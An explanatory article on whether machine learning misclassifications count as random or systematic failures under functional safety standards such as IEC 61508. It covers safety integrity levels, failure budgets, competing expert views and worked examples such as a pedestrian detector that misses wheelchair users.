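# Whether machine learning misclassifications count as random or systematic failures

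## What safety standards mean by random and systematic failure

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, such as whether a camera image shows a pedestrian. Most classifiers today come from machine learning, in which a training procedure fits the program to labelled examples and no engineer writes out the rules. A misclassification is a wrong output for a given input, including a detector's failure to detect an object. Manufacturers want to use classifiers in cars, aircraft, trains, factory machines and medical devices, where a wrong output can injure someone. To do so, they have to satisfy safety standards, which recognise two kinds of failure, random and systematic. The standards use numerical rates for random failures but not for systematic ones, which developers have to prevent by careful work. Engineers disagree about which kind of failure a misclassification is.

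The central standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes for electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Cars and railways have their own standards, adapted from it. Aviation has separate guidance that divides failures in much the same way.

### Safety functions and failure budgets

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. A basic guide from the IEC (2004) gives the example of an electric motor with a sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety. A hazard is any potential source of harm, and a safety function is one meant to reach or keep a safe state when a particular hazard threatens.

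The guide's main example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift to clean the blade. A hazard analysis establishes that when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the safety function must cut the motor and brake the blade to a standstill within one second. A risk assessment then establishes how dependably it must do this. A blade that could take off a hand, under a cover that workers open many times a day, needs a more dependable interlock than one that could cause a bruise once a month. The guide requires "SIL2" for the blade in its example.

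SIL stands for safety integrity level, one of four grades that set both a numerical failure target and the rigour required in development. For a function that acts only occasionally, the target is a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when needed. For a function that acts often or continuously, the target is a frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The book chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces both sets of targets. The last column below, from overview slides by the IEC (2022), gives the factor by which the function reduces risk.

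| SIL | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |

If a machine would otherwise kill someone about once in ten years, a safety function with a risk reduction of 80 reduces that to about once in 800 years. The SIL 4 row has lower limits because the standard does not allow claims of better than one failure in 100,000 demands, or one in a billion hours.

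The target is the total failure probability allowed for the whole safety function, from the sensor to the brake. Engineers divide it among the function's parts, and this divided total is called a failure budget. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a worked example, lists failure rates for a function that closes a valve in response to a pressure reading. The most important are the rates of dangerous failures that nobody notices until the next test. These are 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the pressure transmitter, about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the three control logic modules together, and 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ for the valve assembly.

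A chain with one of each has a total failure rate of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If technicians test the chain once a year, the probability that it has already failed rises from zero just after a test to the rate times 8,760 hours just before the next. The average is half of that, about 0.011, which is slightly too high for SIL 2. The valve accounts for four fifths of it. Testing twice a year would halve the average and bring the chain within the SIL 2 band. If another part with a failure rate is added, such as a camera with a classifier behind it, its rate has to be included in the same sum, and the average must still stay within the SIL limit.

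### The two definitions

Ladkin (2018) quotes both definitions from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. A random hardware failure is one "occurring at a random time" that results from "one or more of the possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware". A systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can remove that cause.

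The contacts of the relay that switches off the blade's motor burn a little with every switching operation. Eventually they weld together, and the blade keeps turning under an open cover. Nobody could have predicted when this would happen. Replacing the relay with a new one of the same type restores the machine to its original condition.

Now suppose that a small computer does the relay's job, and that its program ignores the cover switch whenever someone presses "start" at the instant the cover opens. The blade will keep turning every time this happens. Installing a new computer with the same program won't help, because a programmer has to change the code. Two notes to the definition make the same points in general terms. Repair without modification will usually leave the cause of a systematic failure in place, and a tester can produce the failure by simulating its cause.

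Ladkin warns that "random" does not have its statistical meaning here, and simply "means that your kit breaks". Under a further note, any failure of a safety-related system that is not a random hardware failure counts as systematic. These categories were an imperfect fit for some failures well before machine learning. In a reply under the same title, Morgan (2018) objected that a few stray photons can flip a bit in memory, which is physically a random event but would hardly be called degradation.

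### Why only one kind gets a number

The standard distinguishes random from systematic failures by whether their rates can be predicted. Parts wear out at different speeds, and nobody can foresee when one will break, but over many parts failures occur at a steady and predictable rate. Engineers can look up such rates in handbooks or collect them from life tests. The events that lead to a systematic failure are hard to predict, so nobody can quantify its rate with reasonable accuracy, according to the notes that Ladkin quotes.

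The consultancy exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures* describes another reason for leaving systematic failures out of the count, which came up in the standards committee. The members assumed that a change of design or procedure would fix a systematic failure for good, so it had no place in a forecast. exida thinks this was a mistake and would count all failures, because fixes do not always work, the circumstances that trigger systematic failures seem to occur at random, and a safety device that does nothing when it should act is dangerous however its failure is classified.

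Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, grants part of this, though he writes only about hardware. A design fault lies dormant until some outside influence activates it, and since that influence comes at a random time, the failure does too. But no probability model fits some systematic failures. If high voltage from a railway's traction supply reaches a unit that cannot withstand it, the unit fails at once, and a failure rate measured in the laboratory is useless. In Schäbe's fairly unflattering account, the standards committees instead relied on groups of experts, who compiled lists of measures from experience, hoping to make systematic failures rare enough to neglect compared with random ones.

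According to the IEC slides, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, and SILs were invented because systematic failures were becoming more important in complex systems. The slides cite a British study of 34 incidents with control systems, which traced 44% of them to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, 6% to installation, 20% to later changes, and 15% to operation and maintenance. The sample is small, but nearly two thirds of the incidents came from faults introduced before the system went into operation.

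All software failures count as systematic, because a program does not wear out and IEC 61508 allows for random failures only in hardware. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) points out that the probabilities in the SIL table therefore apply only to random hardware faults. For software, the SIL determines which development techniques engineers should use, but no standard quantifies how effective those techniques have to be. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020) confirms that this omission is deliberate. Instead of a probability, software has a "systematic capability", a non-numerical grade of its fitness for a function at a given SIL.

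Aviation takes a similar approach. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the guidelines for aircraft software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and require more rigorous development the worse the effects of a failure would be. According to the European regulator, EASA, an objective such as "Extremely Improbable" translates, for development errors, into a level of confidence in the development process.

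Trained models have mostly received the same treatment. In medicine, for example, Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022) report in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* that regulators generally treat a machine learning system as software, with large parts generated from data by other software. IEC 61508 may soon cover the subject in more detail. The IEC closed voting on the first part of a third edition on 13 November 2026, and a February 2025 draft of the part containing the definitions, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), adds terms for artificial intelligence. The latest published edition is still the one from 2010.

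### A fixed network with an error rate

Pai explains why it is at least tempting to treat a trained network as ordinary software, whose failures are systematic. Once training is over and the network no longer learns, it is a mathematical function *f* that maps each input to an output. Leaving aside chance in training and in execution, the same input always gives the same output. If *f* mistakes a particular image of a pedestrian for a lamp post today, it will do so tomorrow and in every copy of the product. The error is a systematic failure by the wording of the standard, because nothing has worn out and a tester can reproduce it at will.

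But nobody knows which image the camera will deliver next. Let Pr(*x*) be the probability that input *x* arrives, and let 1_f(*x*) equal 1 if *f* gets *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Pai then defines the failure probability of the network as

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} 1_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

The formula gives the error rate, the share of inputs from a stated distribution that the network gets wrong, by adding up the probabilities of those inputs. All the chance in the formula comes from Pr(*x*), the distribution of inputs, and none comes from *f*. Engineers call this distribution the operational profile when it describes the inputs that a system receives in use.

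Suppose a network can receive 1,000,000 possible images, all equally likely, and misclassifies 1,000 of them. Its error rate is the sum of the probabilities of those 1,000 images, which is 0.1%. Suppose also that 100,000 of the images show night scenes, and that 900 of the errors are on night scenes. For a customer who uses the network only at night, the error rate is 900 in 100,000, or 0.9%. For a customer who uses it only by day, it is 100 in 900,000, or about 0.011%.

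The night customer has roughly eighty times the error rate of the day customer, and both have the same network, down to the last parameter. If each image were one demand on a safety function, and each error a dangerous failure, the daytime figure would fall in the band for SIL 3 and the night figure near the worse end of SIL 2. It makes no sense, then, to speak of the error rate of a network on its own. The rate belongs to the network and its inputs together. (Hardware is not wholly different. Schäbe notes that the failure probabilities of a mechanical part change when the load does.)

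### What hangs on the label

Suppose the developer of this network brings the 0.1% figure to a certifier. If misclassifications are random failures, the figure is the right sort of evidence, and the certifier can check whether it fits the failure budget. Pai uses such a budget for an aircraft system that warns the crew when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. An earlier safety assessment allowed 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight for signs that the network misses, and halved this because an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight.

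If misclassifications are systematic failures, the relevant fact is that 900 of the 1,000 errors happened at night, not that the error rate is 0.1%. Something caused that pattern, perhaps a shortage of night scenes in the training data, and the developer's job is to find and remove the cause.

Certification is difficult under either label. If misclassifications count as random failures, their rate has to meet a numerical target. Adler and Klaes put the misclassification rates of models for common tasks, as of 2022, between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers had applied many of the usual measures. The target for a SIL 4 function is at least ten times stricter than the lowest of those rates. If misclassifications count as systematic failures, the developer has to remove the cause of every error, which requires being able to find it.

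There are four views on whether misclassifications are random or systematic failures. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, treat them as random and would count them toward the limit on dangerous random failures. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, holds that they are systematic, like all software failures, and that measuring them as if they were random does little to uncover the design faults behind them. The chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* provides the basis for a compromise in which software failures are systematic but still have a probability, because the inputs that trigger them may arrive at random. Others would put misclassifications in a separate category, functional insufficiency, meaning a limit of specification or performance that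 can cause harm even though nothing has broken. The car standard ISO 21448 covers such cases, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes as systems that work as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities.

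## The view that misclassifications are random failures

Braband works for the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the inspection company TÜV Rheinland. Their argument starts with the hazard analysis, in which engineers treat the control system as a black box, whether it contains relays, ordinary software or a neural network. If a wrong output can injure someone, the box needs a safety integrity level (SIL). The contents may affect only how engineers show that the box meets that level.

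The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not recommend artificial intelligence at SIL 2 or higher. Braband and Schäbe think that this entry concerns AI that reconfigures a control system after a fault and so makes it unpredictable. On their reading, a network that carries out the safety function itself would be a feature of the system, and the entry would not apply to it.

### Machine learning as curve fitting

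Braband and Schäbe compare machine learning to fitting a straight line through points on a graph. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small data sets that give the same line and summary statistics, to at least two decimal places. An engineer who saw only the statistics would trust all four lines equally. In the first set, the points scatter evenly around the line. In the second, they follow a curve, so a straight line is the wrong model. In the third, a single outlier tilts the line. In the fourth, all points but one have the same horizontal position, so the slope depends entirely on that one point.

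A classifier's training examples form clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, one cloud for each category, and a true boundary runs somewhere between the clouds. Training approximates this boundary from a sample. A different sample would have produced a slightly different boundary, so the learned parameters are random quantities with some spread. Braband and Schäbe infer from this that the classifier's decisions "will also be random, with some errors".

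Braband and Schäbe read IEC 61508 as requiring a predictable system. Developers of conventional equipment achieve this by making systematic failures rare enough to neglect and keeping random failures below a limit. A trained classifier can be predictable only statistically, by erring at a known and sufficiently low rate. They conclude that its errors add to the dangerous random failures and count toward the same limit as worn relays and stuck valves. They call this a key difference from normal systems, in which software has only systematic errors.

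On this view, an error rate is only as reliable as the statistics behind it, so the developer has to disclose the model to the assessor and justify it. For neural networks, part of the justification comes from the universial approximation theorems, which show that a network with one hidden layer and enough nodes can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The theorems guarantee only that such a network exists, and training may not find it. The developer would still have to argue that a continuous function can separate the categories, which depends on the application.

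The training data must be representative, and every copy of the product must operate in surroundings like those in the data, which may require rules about where customers can use it. The developer also needs a way to detect outliers. A single error on the training data can matter a great deal, because a classifier that gets one point near the boundary wrong will probably get the neighbouring points wrong too. The classifier must therefore get all the training data right, or the developer must be able to calculate the error probability well, with confidence bounds because the parameters are estimated from a sample.

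### A worked example with two classes

Braband and Schäbe illustrate the calculation with a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured number, *X*. For example, "left" could mean that a person is standing in a machine's danger zone, and "right" that the zone is clear. Readings for "left" follow a normal distribution with mean *m*_L and standard deviation *σ*_L, and readings for "right" follow another with mean *m*_R and standard deviation *σ*_R. The system reports "left" if *X* is at most a threshold *z*, and "right" if *X* is larger.

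It can make two errors. The first kind is to report "right" when the truth is "left", so that the machine starts with someone in the zone. The second kind is to report "left" when the zone is clear, which stops the machine for nothing. Their probabilities are

$$\alpha = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z - m_L}{\sigma_L}\right), \qquad \beta = \Phi\left(\frac{z - m_R}{\sigma_R}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and spread 1 is at most *x*.

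For a SIL 1 function, the probability of failure on demand must not exceed 0.1. The authors give half of this to the hardware and half to the classifier. They then split the classifier's half again:

$$0.05 = \alpha + 2\gamma, \qquad \alpha = 0.025, \quad \gamma = 0.0125$$

The term *γ* accounts for uncertainty about the true mean and spread, which the developer must estimate from a sample. The developer replaces each estimate with a pessimistic bound, chosen so that the true value lies beyond it with probability *γ*. The dangerous error depends on two bounds, one for the mean and one for the spread, so the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 2*γ*. Even if a wrong bound caused a failure on every demand, the total probability of failure would be at most *α* + 2*γ*.

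Suppose first that the developer somehow knows that the "left" readings have mean 0 and spread 1. An *α* of 0.025 then puts the threshold at *z* = 1.96. Now suppose that the developer has only 100 "left" readings, which happen to have a mean of exactly 0 and a spread of exactly 1. The pessimistic values are larger:

$$m_L^{\text{upper}} = 0 + \frac{2.276}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 0.228, \qquad \sigma_L^{\text{upper}} = \sqrt{\frac{99}{70.2}} \approx 1.188$$

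The number 2.276 comes from the t distribution and 70.2 from the chi-squared distribution, both with 99 degrees of freedom and *γ* = 0.0125. The threshold becomes

$$z = 0.228 + 1.96 \times 1.188 \approx 2.56$$

(Two of the paper's printed formulas shift the means in the opposite direction, which would make the error look smaller. The calculation here follows the paper's text, which asks for the least favourable values.)

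The higher threshold causes more needless stops. If the readings for a clear zone have mean 4 and spread 1, the machine stops needlessly in about 2% of cases with the threshold at 1.96 and about 7.5% at 2.56. Braband and Schäbe leave the calculation for SIL 4, where the limit is 0.0001, to the reader. The same split gives a threshold of about 4.06 if the mean and spread are known, or about 6.1 if they come from 100 readings. With the threshold at 6.1, the system would take 98% of clear zones for occupied ones. The result also depends on the readings following a normal curve out to several standard deviations from the mean, which 100 readings can't confirm.

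This is stricter than normal practice in one respect. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railways and other organisations, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) observe that, to their knowledge, conventional safety assessments do not quantify the uncertainty of the results.

But *α* and *γ* are different kinds of quantity. *α* is a share of demands, meaning that the machine misses 25 of every 1,000 people in the danger zone. *γ* is the chance that the developer drew an unlucky sample on one occasion. If that happened, the threshold is wrong in every machine of this type; otherwise, it is wrong in none. The paper acknowledges the difference by calling the reading of *γ* Bayesian, meaning that it expresses a degree of belief about a fixed but unknown value. So half of the classifier's budget covers the possibility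 of a single mistake in development, which seems rather like a systematic failure.

Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the readings are normally distributed, which a developer would have to justify in practice. They end with a research challenge that is only slightly harder. Someone receives a set of points in two dimensions, already sorted into two classes, and can ask for more points up to a limit. The process that generated the points is unknown, and the decision is safety-related. The challenge is to find assumptions under which this person can make a safety argument that meets a recognised standard, and to show how those assumptions could be checked in practice. They say that if nobody can solve this, at least some kinds of AI are unusable for safety functions. In the meantime, they see only two ways to avoid an extensive assessment. Either the AI does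 nothing that could hurt anyone, or a simple conventional system with the required SIL checks its decisions and blocks the dangerous ones.

### Testing instead of modelling

Two years later, Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, added a second way to bound the error probability, which needs no model of the data. The developer trains the classifier, freezes it, and tests it on a large representative sample with known answers. If the true error probability is *p*, and one test does not affect the next, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. After *n* tests without an error, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error probability is at most 3/*n*.

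For the SIL 1 example, 60 faultless tests would support an error probability of 0.05. Supporting half the SIL 4 limit would take 60,000. Each test has to be a realistic demand on the safety function, such as a person on the track, and such events are rare. According to the 2020 paper, evidence from operating hours would require three million failure-free hours at SIL 1 and 300 million at SIL 4, or about 34,000 years for a single unit. Braband and Schäbe therefore expect testing to work only for low SILs. For higher ones they still want an analytical model, and they report that nobody had yet produced a safety case for an AI with sole responsibility for a safety-relevant decision.

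### A failure rate for AI

In a 2019 talk, Henrik Putzer, who led a working group on AI at the German standards body DKE, proposed a quantity called λ_AI. Lambda is the usual symbol for a component's failure rate. Braband and Schäbe describe λ_AI as similar to a hazard rate but complain that Putzer gave no concise definition of it, a complaint they repeated in 2022.

Putzer's published work explains why he wanted a separate quantity for AI. *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020) proposes a development process that treats AI as a third technology beside hardware and software, with its own design steps. In fortiss' *Artificial intelligence*, an interview with two researchers from the Bavarian software institute, Putzer says that engineers first developed failure rates for electronics and later systematic design methods for software. He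 says AI now brings a third type of malfunction, related to uncertainty, and that engineers need new methods to determine the likelihood of failure for neural networks.

His colleague Harald Rueß says that image recognition gets perhaps 95 to 98% of cases right, but a safety-critical system that reads traffic signs would need well over 99.9999%.

In *Neuer Standard* (2021), an interview in the German trade magazine medizin&technik, Putzer calls the new type "uncertainty-related faults". They arise because nobody can say exactly how a network compresses its data, which features it picks out, or how it combines them into a result. He agrees with Braband and Schäbe that AI needs a rate, but does not class its errors with random hardware failures.

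The missing definition is a problem for any calculation that uses λ_AI. *Rückblick 3. SIL-Slam* (Knödler, Kindermann and colleagues, 2022), a set of slides from a meeting of German safety engineers, includes a formula for the probability of failure on demand of an AI component. The formula multiplies λ_AI by half the interval between tests, with corrections for tests that find only some of the faults. Marco Knödler, who presented the formula, was sceptical of it and put a question mark beside it.

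This is the same calculation as for the valve in the earlier example, which can get stuck unnoticed between tests. A trained and frozen network cannot fail in this way, so its chance of missing the next pedestrian is the same a day after a test as a year later, if the conditions of use are the same. Testing twice as often would therefore change nothing, although according to the formula it would halve the AI's contribution. Knödler suspected this. His motto was "better systematically right than randomly wrong", and his slides quote an article he co-authored on why probability calculations cannot make up for a lack of systematic work.

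Defining λ_AI as the error rate multiplied by the number of demands per hour would avoid this problem. If a network misses 0.1% of pedestrians, and a pedestrian steps in front of the vehicle once every ten hours, the result is 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, ten times too many even for SIL 1. But like the error rate, this λ_AI would depend on where and when customers use the network, so a manufacturer could not print it on a data sheet.

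### Random errors and random failures

Delseny and colleagues take the distinction between random and systematic errors from measurement theory. Random errors make repeated measurements of the same quantity differ, while a systematic error comes from a limit in the measuring process that makes every measurement wrong in the same way. They say that standards for cars consider both kinds of error for hardware but only systematic errors for software. They describe machine learning as "stochastic by nature and therefore affected by random errors", and add that it inherits both kinds of error from the measured data it learns from. They conclude that the existing software standards do not fit machine learning and that new ones have to address both kinds of error.

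They connect this to a familiar result in statistics. Let *f*(*x*) be the correct value for an input *x*, and let *f̂*_D(*x*) be the output of a model that someone has trained on a data set *D*. Averaged over all the data sets that chance might have supplied, and leaving aside noise in the correct values themselves, the squared error is

$$E_D\left[(\hat f_D(x) - f(x))^2\right] = \left(E_D[\hat f_D(x)] - f(x)\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_D\left(\hat f_D(x)\right)$$

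The first term on the right is the square of the bias, the error that remains when the output is averaged over training sets. Fitting a straight line to Anscombe's curved points produces bias. The second term is the variance, which measures how much the output changes from one training set to another. Bias may seem to correspond to systematic failures and variance to random ones.

The match does not hold, as the machine with the danger zone shows. Suppose many developers build it, and each collects 100 "left" readings and sets the threshold at the estimated mean plus 1.96 times the estimated spread. Their thresholds will scatter by chance around 1.96, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, and this scatter is variance. One developer's machine might have a threshold of 1.79 and overlook 3.7% of the people in the zone, while another's might have a threshold of 2.13 and overlook 1.7%.

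The first developer's machine, and every copy of it, will always fail to detect a person who produces a reading of 1.85, while the second developer's machine will always detect them. Only moving the threshold would help, and that is a design change. The variance was random while the developers were collecting their data, but in the finished product it is a systematic failure as IEC 61508 defines it. It is also a systematic error by Delseny and colleagues' measurement definition, since the same reading always leads to the same wrong answer.

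The same objection applies to Braband and Schäbe. The parameters are random quantities, but training fixes them once, so their randomness does not imply that the finished classifier's decisions are random. In their 2022 article, they state that the AI "is not deterministic", but they deal only with systems that stay unchanged after training, and such a system normally gives the same output for the same input.

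Delseny and colleagues warn that this part of the white paper is work in progress and may use words inconsistently. They say in a footnote that they replaced "failure" with "error" in the definitions from the car standard ISO 26262 to keep the terms uniform. However, this change makes the statistical and engineering senses of "random" look closer than they are.

Only the arrival of inputs is still random in the finished product, as in Pai's formula. The failure therefore does occur "at a random time", but it does not result from a degradation mechanism in the hardware, which the standard's definition also requires.

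### Why the number might still belong in the budget

Even if defenders of the view stop calling misclassifications random, they still have a good argument for including them in the failure budget. The budget is meant to show how often a safety function will fail, and hardware failures belong in it because their rate is predictable, not because metal wears out. A developer can also measure a classifier's error rate on a large sample, and that rate should hold as long as the inputs in use resemble the sample. If it does, the standard's reason for excluding systematic failures doesn't apply to misclassifications.

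Leaving misclassifications out of the calculation also understates how often the function fails. The pressure sensor, control logic and valve from the earlier example, tested twice a year, fail on about 0.6% of demands and so meet SIL 2. Adding a classifier that misses 1% of the events to which the function should respond raises the failure rate to about 1.6% of demands, which is outside the SIL 2 band. If the certifier calls the misses systematic and excludes them, the calculated figure stays at 0.6%, even though the classifier is the largest source of failures.

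Delseny and colleagues draw a practical rule from a similar comparison, between a model's uncertainty and the acceptable risk. If the uncertainty is far above the acceptable risk, careful development alone is not enough, and the system needs an independent safeguard. If the two are of the same order of magnitude, developers need to consider both the model's errors and ordinary engineering faults. Developers can ignore the uncertainty and apply the existing standards as they are only if it is far below the acceptable risk.

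This is a strong case for assigning misclassifications a probability, but a weaker one for calling them random failures, because one could admit that they are systematic and still estimate their probability. Braband and Schäbe came close to admitting this in 2022. They wrote that if the classifier gets an input wrong during validation, it will get the same input wrong in use, and probably similar ones too, and that one could interpret this as a systematic error. They then asked whether anyone may put into service a system known to react wrongly to certain inputs. One alternative would be to exclude those inputs and everything near them. Another would be to require error-free validation, but then it is unclear what should happen when an error turns up in operation. They concluded, with some hesitation, that one will probably have to tolerate errors and accept a certain hazard rate. This conclusion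 rests more on the lack of a workable alternative than on the nature of the errors.

Later work on railways has kept to numerical targets. Thomas and Conrad (2025) report in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that Braband and other colleagues worked out targets for automated driving functions in 2023. Those targets ranged from SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. Building on this work, the German research project safe.trAIn chose a probability of failure on demand of 1% for systems that watch the track. That is lenient compared with most of the SIL table, but human drivers do far worse. In a study that Thomas and Conrad cite, drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility. By the 3/*n* rule, a classifier allotted the whole 1% would need 300 representative encounters without a miss.

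## The view that every misclassification is a design fault

A detector that meets a 1% error target may still miss the same pedestrians every time. Engineers who regard misclassifications as systematic failures care less about the error rate than about what those pedestrians have in common, because that may help them find a fault in the design.

### The argument from the definition

A frozen network does not wear out, and it repeats its mistake whenever it receives the same input. The computer that runs it can fail, but Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, treat such faults separately. If a neuron randomly changes its connections during operation, they class this as a conventional fault in the software that runs the network, even though it looks specific to neural networks.

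The network's own mistakes must originate in its development. Salay and colleagues list faults in the training set, the learning algorithm and the structure of the network. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, adds wrong labels, which it counts among the main causes of learning errors. It also points out that a network cannot learn what is not in the data. Petersen and colleagues cite one system that diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patient traits and hospital routines, almost regardless of the X-ray, and another, meant to recognise melanoma, that was influenced by surgical markings on the skin.

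A misclassification meets the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure because only a change to the data, labels, architecture, training or specification would remove it.

The argument is weakest in the step from an error to its cause. In a 2019 exchange on the safety engineers' mailing list, Bruce Hunter suggested that machine learning failures have a deterministic relation to a cause, namely the learning process, the environment and the data, though he thought it too early to dismiss them as just software failures. Ladkin (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, questioned the deterministic relation. Neural networks involve trillions of calculations with rounded numbers, and he doubted that anyone could determine the effect of the rounding errors.

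But this doubt is about what engineers can find out. A computer rounds by fixed rules, so an error can have a deterministic cause even if nobody can trace it. Defenders of the view can also cite the note that any failure other than a random hardware failure counts as systematic, which spares them from tracing the cause. This justifies the label, but the developer learns from it only that the hardware didn't break. Finding out whether a redesign can remove each error takes experiments.

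Petersen and colleagues argue that if all software faults are systematic, so are all faults of a medical machine learning system. They compare biased datasets and fragile models to ordinary software bugs, though they note that the standard does not explicitly classify machine learning failures. The technical report partly supports this view. Its glossary has an entry for systematic failure but none for random failure, and it extends the usual measures against systematic failures to AI. However, it also mentions that both systematic and random errors can occur during training.

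### Old failure modes and new faults

A failure mode is a way a part can fail, such as a valve sticking open or sticking shut. The car standard ISO 26262 requires engineers to analyse how faults lead to failures that could hurt someone. Salay and colleagues found that learned components have their own kinds of fault, which need their own debugging tools, but no failure modes of their own. A fault in training can only raise the error rate, so that the component gives a wrong output for some input, and most failures of ordinary software also take that form. The researchers concluded that the standard's existing recommendations for failure analysis apply to machine learning.

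This argument is rather hasty. "A wrong output for some input" covers both missing a pedestrian and detecting one who isn't there, which are very different events for the driver behind. The argument supports treating a learned component as a kind of software, but it does not show that developers can prevent its failures the way they prevent those of other software. Salay and colleagues also accept that a learned component will fail periodically, even on test data, and that its measured error rate comes with only a statistical guarantee.

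Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, reported that the committees drafting aviation guidance for machine learning disagreed on whether a trained model has failure modes and failure rates, and that opinion divided just as it had over conventional software. The European regulator EASA had accepted both concepts for trained models, which Pai thought contradicted its position that software has neither.

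### Khlaaf's case against hardware-style rates

Khlaaf wrote her paper in March 2023 for the security company Trail of Bits, partly in response to researchers who had applied risk techniques from hardware engineering to AI. Those techniques rely on measured lifetimes and repair times, but software fails differently. Her example is a race condition, in which two strands of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. Such a bug may appear only once in several months, but it is still a design fault that someone has to fix in the code.

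Khlaaf claims that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help to uncover the design problems behind systematic failures.

Khlaaf's claim of infeasibility is most convincing for general models such as GPT-3, which much of her paper is about. These have so many possible uses that nobody can say which inputs a safety test should represent. The claim is less convincing for a frozen detector with one task, because the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on its error rate if the developer can draw a representative sample. Khlaaf also calls machine learning models non-deterministic, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires a deterministic relation between failure and cause. For fixed classifiers, her argument is stronger without the premise of non-determinism.

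Her other claim holds up better. A rate shows how often a component errs, but not why, and it leaves out failures that arise from how components work together. In March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin (2024) recounts in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the car sensed her as an obstacle, but its classification of her kept changing and resetting during the last five seconds. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic brakes in favour of its own system, which did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision. An accurate error rate for the classifier would not have covered the braking system.

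Khlaaf would begin with the operational design domain, which describes the specific conditions in which a system is meant to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Engineers would look for hazards within that domain and then apply development methods whose rigour matches the risk.

### A detector that always misses the same people

The practical worry is that failure rates let a developer accept a known, repeatable danger as if it were bad luck. Suppose that a car's detector was trained on images of people on foot and never recognises anyone in a wheelchair. The technical report also gives wheelchair users as an example of why a complete safety requirement is hard to write, since "detect all pedestrians" doesn't specify who counts as a pedestrian. In 100,000 encounters, the detector might perform as follows.

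| Pedestrians | Encounters | Misses | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 99,800 | 100 | 0.1% |
| In a wheelchair | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| All | 100,000 | 300 | 0.3% |

If each encounter is one demand on the safety function, 0.3% falls within the band for SIL 2 and is less than a third of the 1% that the safe.trAIn project chose for trains. But the detector in every car of that model misses wheelchair users at every crossing, whereas a valve that failed on 0.3% of demands would expose everyone to the same small risk.

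Suppose the developer notices the pattern during testing. If misses count toward the limit on random failures, as Braband and Schäbe propose, the detector has met its target even if the developer does nothing for the wheelchair users. If misses count as systematic failures, 200 misses with an obvious common feature are evidence of a fault, probably in the training data, and the developer has to correct it.

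The technical report contains a similar warning, that a metric can obscure safety issues because it reduces information. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) found the same habit when they reviewed past disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a classifier's accuracy). Organisations often calculate the risk of an accident by multiplying the failure probabilities of individual components. They assume that these probabilities are low, sometimes only because the manufacturer says so, and then ignore the risk.

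Kroll and colleagues also describe a real case in which the design was at fault. A US healthcare model selected high-risk patients for additional care, and its developers used patients' past healthcare costs as a proxy for severity of illness. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but failed to see that their choice of variable was causing it. A test against cost records would not have counted these cases as errors, because the model could predict costs perfectly and still overlook sick people. The remedy, which no failure rate would have revealed, was to change what the model predicts.

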